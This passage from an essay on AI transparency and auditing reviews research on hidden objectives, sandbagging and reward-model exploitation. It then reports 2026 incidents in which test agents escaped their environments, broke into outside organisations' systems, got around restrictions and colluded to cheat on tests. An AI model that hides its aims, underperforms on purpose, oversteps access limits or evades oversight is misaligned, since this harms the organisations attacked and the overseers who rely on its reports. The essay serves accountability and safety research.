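Delaying publication works well against gaming, because people gain little from exploiting a rule that is no longer in use. But it can leave outsiders with stale evidence, as in France, where the newest code that campaigners obtained was years out of date. An agency could shorten the delay by publishing each version as soon as a new one replaces it, unless the two are so similar that the old version would reveal the new one. Until publication, people harmed by the rule still cannot use it in an appeal. Delay also does little to protect the privacy of people in the training data.

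Synthetic data can help protect privacy by letting outsiders run a model on invented records that imitate the statistical patterns in real ones. But the invented records may omit the pattern that matters. Suppose members of group A move house more often than members of group B, and the city's system penalises recent moves. If the invented records had the right number of moves overall but spread them evenly between the groups, the disparity would shrink or vanish in the test results. If they imitated the real records too closely, they could reveal unusual individuals. Synthetic data are therefore better for checking how software handles a particular input, such as a blank savings field, than for proving what happened to real claimants.

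Giving the real code and data to a court or regulator in confidence answers most of the objections, because judges won't use them to game a welfare score or sell a competing product. The public then depends on the court's or regulator's skill and curiosity, so it would help to let the claimant's own expert examine the material under the same duty of confidentiality. The Dutch government feared that people would change their behaviour to evade SyRI. That was a reason to keep the model from the public, but not from judges, who could have examined it in private.

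## Does the answer change for general-purpose models and AI agents?

If the Dutch government had shown judges SyRI's model in private, the judges would probably have found a list of risk indicators with points for each. The model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is much harder to examine because it consists of billions of weights, none of which corresponds to a rule that a judge could compare with the law. It is also general-purpose, so the same model can draft a letter, summarise medical notes or write software. An agent uses such a model to carry out a task over many steps, such as searching the web, running programs and sending messages, often without anyone approving each step.

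### One model, thousands of uses

Suppose the city that checks benefit claims replaces its scoring system with a general-purpose model rented from an AI company. Staff write instructions telling the model to read each claim and recommend whether to check it. Neither the city nor the company could disclose the whole system alone. The city has the instructions, claims and recommendations, while the company has the weights and training data and may not know that the city uses its model for benefits.

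The weights would reveal little about how the city uses the model. If staff instructed it to check recent movers more closely, it might flag more of group A without any change to the weights. An outsider would need the instructions and the log to notice. But the model might also have learned to flag people with certain surnames more often. Every organisation that used it to judge people could then have the same problem, and the city could not fix it. A register entry that only names the product helps little in either case. For example, 37 of 45 American agencies listed Microsoft Copilot in a file that gave no detail on its uses.

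Agents add another difficulty. The city's old software produced one score for each claim, but an agent might take 200 steps to investigate one. If one step in 1,000 goes wrong, about 18% of investigations will contain at least one bad step. The final recommendation may look reasonable even if the agent opened a file it had no right to see. A log of only the recommendation would not show this, while a log of every step would be too long for most people to read.

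### A hidden objective

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues made an early case that outside auditors, who were often limited to black-box testing, needed to see inside these models. With access to the weights, auditors could search more efficiently for inputs that cause failures, examine the model's internal activity, and train it further to see what it was capable of. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see the training data, documentation and results of the company's own tests. A company could allow this without giving away a copy of the model, for example by having auditors work on its premises. Their argument was mostly about what auditors could do with deeper access, as there was little evidence yet that it helped them find more hidden problems.

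In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a secret objective and asked four teams to find it. The objective concerned reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training in place of a human judge. The researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained their model on made-up documents describing these mistakes, and then on examples of answers that exploited some of them. The model also began to exploit mistakes it had only read about, which suggests it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. Finally, they trained it not to admit to this aim.

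Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data and getting the model to write the user's side of a conversation, where it revealed more. They also used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into patterns a person can label.

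The result favours access to internals, but four teams is a small sample. The successful teams also had the weights and the training data, so their success does not show which mattered more. The data may have made the task unusually easy, because it contained documents describing the mistakes the model exploited. A company whose model picked up a bad objective by accident might have no such documents.

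### Asking questions or looking inside

Newer tests make looking inside models seem less useful. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an AI agent could find hidden behaviours in 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and the researchers had trained all the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

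The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best addition was a second AI model that wrote many varied prompts for the model under investigation, which raised success to 58%. The three best tools all worked this way, without using the model's internals. Tools that did use the internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by between three and four percentage points on average on models with stronger training against confessing.

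In one case, a sparse autoencoder helped an auditor, but prompting tools helped more. The model being audited was hostile to AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. By chatting with the model, the auditor found this in one of 16 attempts. The sparse autoencoder picked up patterns related to regulation, and the auditor used these to decide what to ask about, which raised the number of successes to eight. With the best prompting tools, the auditor succeeded in 15 attempts.

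These prompting tools still need more access than most outsiders have. They write the start of the model's answer for it or have it continue plain text outside the usual chat format, which someone using an ordinary chatbot app can't do. The auditor, a fairly small AI model called Claude Haiku 4.5, also sometimes failed to follow up good evidence from inside the model it was auditing. A stronger auditor might have made better use of that evidence.

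Questioning may also look effective only because the test model readily states its bias. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that audits based only on questions were more successful the more often a test model stated its planted bias, with a correlation of 0.79. A model that concealed its aims well would be harder to catch this way.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects. They trained 720 small models to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule, such as deciding whether to break a safety policy based on how closely people were watching. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some were not trained to explain it, and some confidently gave a false explanation. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's answers and had to predict the others.

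When the model's explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as using any tool to examine its internals. When they were missing or false, the best tools, which measure how strongly each input affects the answer, improved the auditor's accuracy by three to five percentage points. Other popular tools, including sparse autoencoders, gave no reliable benefit. The gain is small, but it came in the cases that matter most for oversight, since an auditor who could trust a model's explanations would have little need to examine its internals.

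The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, set its auditors a harder problem. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tests. A dangerous model could use this tactic, called sandbagging, to appear harmless. A second team had to identify the two. After 160 person-hours with the models' answers and tools that read their internal activity, it caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly accused all three honest models.

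The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They still classified only two of the five correctly, but the training produced the most useful evidence. Training on a single worked example of a correct answer was enough to make the sandbagging models perform at their full ability. This training sometimes improved the other models too, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging.

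The first team had designed its models to fool the auditors, which probably made them harder to catch than a model that learned to sandbag by accident. In all these experiments, researchers planted the behaviour themselves, and none of the models was in public use. Still, the results suggest that "access to internals" is too broad a demand. Reading the weights has helped auditors only a little. Training data can help a lot if it describes the problem, and auditors who are allowed to train a copy of the model can find abilities that questioning it does not reveal.

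### What companies disclose about building and use

Few outsiders have either kind of access, so they depend mainly on what companies publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 such disclosures. The newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers 13 companies. On average, these companies disclosed the following:

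| Subject | Average score | Share of available points |
|---|---|---|
| How the company built the model, including data and computing power | 9.2 of 34 | 27% |
| The model itself, including its abilities and risks | 13.8 of 30 | 46% |
| How people may use the model, how they do use it, and its effects | 17.8 of 36 | 49% |

The last row, which makes companies seem much more open about use than about how they build models, combines rules about use with facts about use. Companies scored 69% for their policies on acceptable use and 75% for advice and safeguards for customers. They scored only 25% for data on actual use and 29% for data on its impact, about as low as their scores for computing power (26%) and where their training data came from (31%). No company gave detailed figures on how much people used its main model.

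Even the 25% may be too high, because a company can earn a point on the index by saying it lacks a piece of information and naming whoever holds it. IBM (80%) and the business software company Writer (100%) scored highest for usage data, but both said they lacked information from customers about how much they used the models and for what. These admissions are honest, and outsiders can learn from them whom to ask, but they don't reveal any harm.

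The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) fell to 41, from 58 in 2024, though not all of this was due to greater secrecy. The researchers replaced more than half of the questions and made others stricter. They also had less help, because only 30% of the companies they approached agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. IBM scored 95, so a company can be open despite commercial pressure.

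### Usage and misuse reports

Some companies do publish research on how people use their models. Wan and colleagues single out Anthropic, which has analysed a million conversations with its model, Claude, and studied the kinds of work people do with it. Those conversations were with consumers, so they would not have included a city using Claude to check benefit claims. The results show which tasks are common, but not how often Claude did them badly.

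OpenAI has published some estimates of possible harm, the kind of figure Kapoor and Narayanan had asked for. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 1.2 million of about 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. The estimate revealed the scale of a problem that nobody outside the company could have measured. But outsiders could not check how OpenAI had identified these conversations, and the figure did not show what happened to the people afterwards.

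Companies choose which cases to describe in their reports on misuse, and most are cases they caught. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to help extort money from at least 17 organisations. Such a report can warn possible victims and help other companies recognise the same methods, but it can't show how common the problem is. A company that bans 1,000 accounts for fraud may have caught nearly all the fraudsters or only one in a hundred. To find out, it would have to check a random sample of the accounts it had not suspected, as the city would with unflagged claims.

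Developers of open models cannot report on copies that people run on their own computers. Outsiders may therefore know almost nothing about how people use such a model, even when they can examine its weights.

### What the new laws make public

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws requiring some disclosure from the companies that build the most advanced models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

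| Law | What the public can see | What goes to officials |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The company's safety framework, and a report on each new model with a summary of its risk assessments | Reports of critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and summaries of the risks from models used inside the company |
| RAISE Act | The company's safety framework | Registration details, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
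| EU AI Act | A summary of the training data | Technical documents on request, serious incidents involving the most powerful models, and access to a model for testing |

None of these laws requires a company to publish a model's weights, its logs or figures on how people use it. Wan and colleagues say the EU AI Act requires little public disclosure from model developers. The EU's voluntary code of practice encourages companies to consider publishing more of their documents.

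The published frameworks can still help a watchdog, because they contain promises that others can check. Fortune (2026) reports that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it had complied, and that a statement in the model's safety report only clarified ambiguous wording in its framework. Because both documents were public, outsiders could compare them and take part in the dispute. But they could not find out whether the state was investigating the complaint, because officials would neither confirm nor deny it.

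SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's open-records law. From 2027 the state will publish an annual summary that doesn't name companies. A reader might learn that several incidents occurred, but not which model was involved or whether the company had fixed the problem. There are good reasons to keep some details secret, such as an unfixed security flaw, but they don't justify withholding a company's name indefinitely.

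### Agents outside their test environments

In July 2026, two companies disclosed incidents that outsiders might otherwise have known little about. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Both companies' incidents happened while they were testing how well the models could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems.

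Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and had told the public that an AI agent was responsible. Outsiders would therefore have known about that attack without OpenAI's statement, but perhaps not whose models had carried it out. In the Anthropic incidents, the company had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published its account, and neither had noticed anything. Without Anthropic's disclosure, even they might never have known.

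A register of AI in use would not have revealed these incidents, because they happened in tests inside the companies. One of OpenAI's models was a research prototype it never intended to release. The weights would not have revealed the incidents either, since they contain no record of what a model did after training. But an inspector who can run a model might find that it is prone to such behaviour. According to *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that agents from both companies took unauthorised actions in its own tests. Such testing can give a warning, but it can't show that a model has already broken into a particular organisation.

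After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the logs of 141,006 test runs and found the three incidents within about a day. The earliest dated from April, so the company had held the evidence for months without noticing it. The incidents involved only six runs, about one in 23,500. An auditor who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of them, so finding them took a search of all the logs.

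The logs also helped explain the models' behaviour. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the tests meant that they did. One model recognised that it was attacking a real system and carried on, while another recognised this and stopped. Anthropic concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, but it accepted that one model's conduct had fallen short of what it wanted. Anthropic was judging incidents caused by its own models, so it matters that it was arranging for METR, an independent AI evaluator, to review all the transcripts.

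The technical report on the incident that OpenAI (2026) published in August shows that a company's first disclosure can leave out important facts. According to the summary in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team had seen agents getting around restrictions about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff looked into the alert and decided that the test did not need to stop. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) also reports that employees failed to notice for weeks that models had begun working together to cheat on tests.

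The report also gave a possible cause of the agents' behaviour. According to Axios, OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded models during training after they used methods they were not supposed to use, which may have reinforced the behaviour. An outsider with only the logs from July would have seen what the agents did, but would have needed the training records to learn that OpenAI may have accidentally encouraged it.

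The disclosures had effects beyond the two companies. Meta said that its models had also hacked real systems during testing, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states asked OpenAI to preserve documents. OpenAI restricted access to the prototype and delayed the release of another model, while Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it first found suspicious records. By late September, the companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. These were not necessarily all break-ins, but the total suggests that the first announcements covered only a small part of what needed checking.

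It is unclear whether the new laws would have forced the companies to disclose any of this. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that exposed data and hurt nobody might meet neither condition. Even if it met one, the company would report it to the state in confidence. The EU AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so OpenAI could argue that the Act did not cover its unreleased prototype.

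European regulators are nevertheless using the Act to question companies. *Еврокомиссия расследует «побеги» ИИ-агентов OpenAI и Anthropic из тестовых сред* (2026), from the Russian technology publisher Открытые системы, reports that the European Commission has begun investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission's AI Office found the companies' documents insufficient and asked for more information about their safety procedures, outside evaluations and monitoring of models. Regulators can demand far more than a journalist can, but they began by asking about incidents that the companies had already made public.

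OpenAI also asked two outside reviewers, METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved. OpenAI said they would publish the terms of their work along with their findings. Those terms matter because a reviewer who sees only the runs OpenAI selects can check the company's explanation of the known incident but cannot tell whether there were other incidents.
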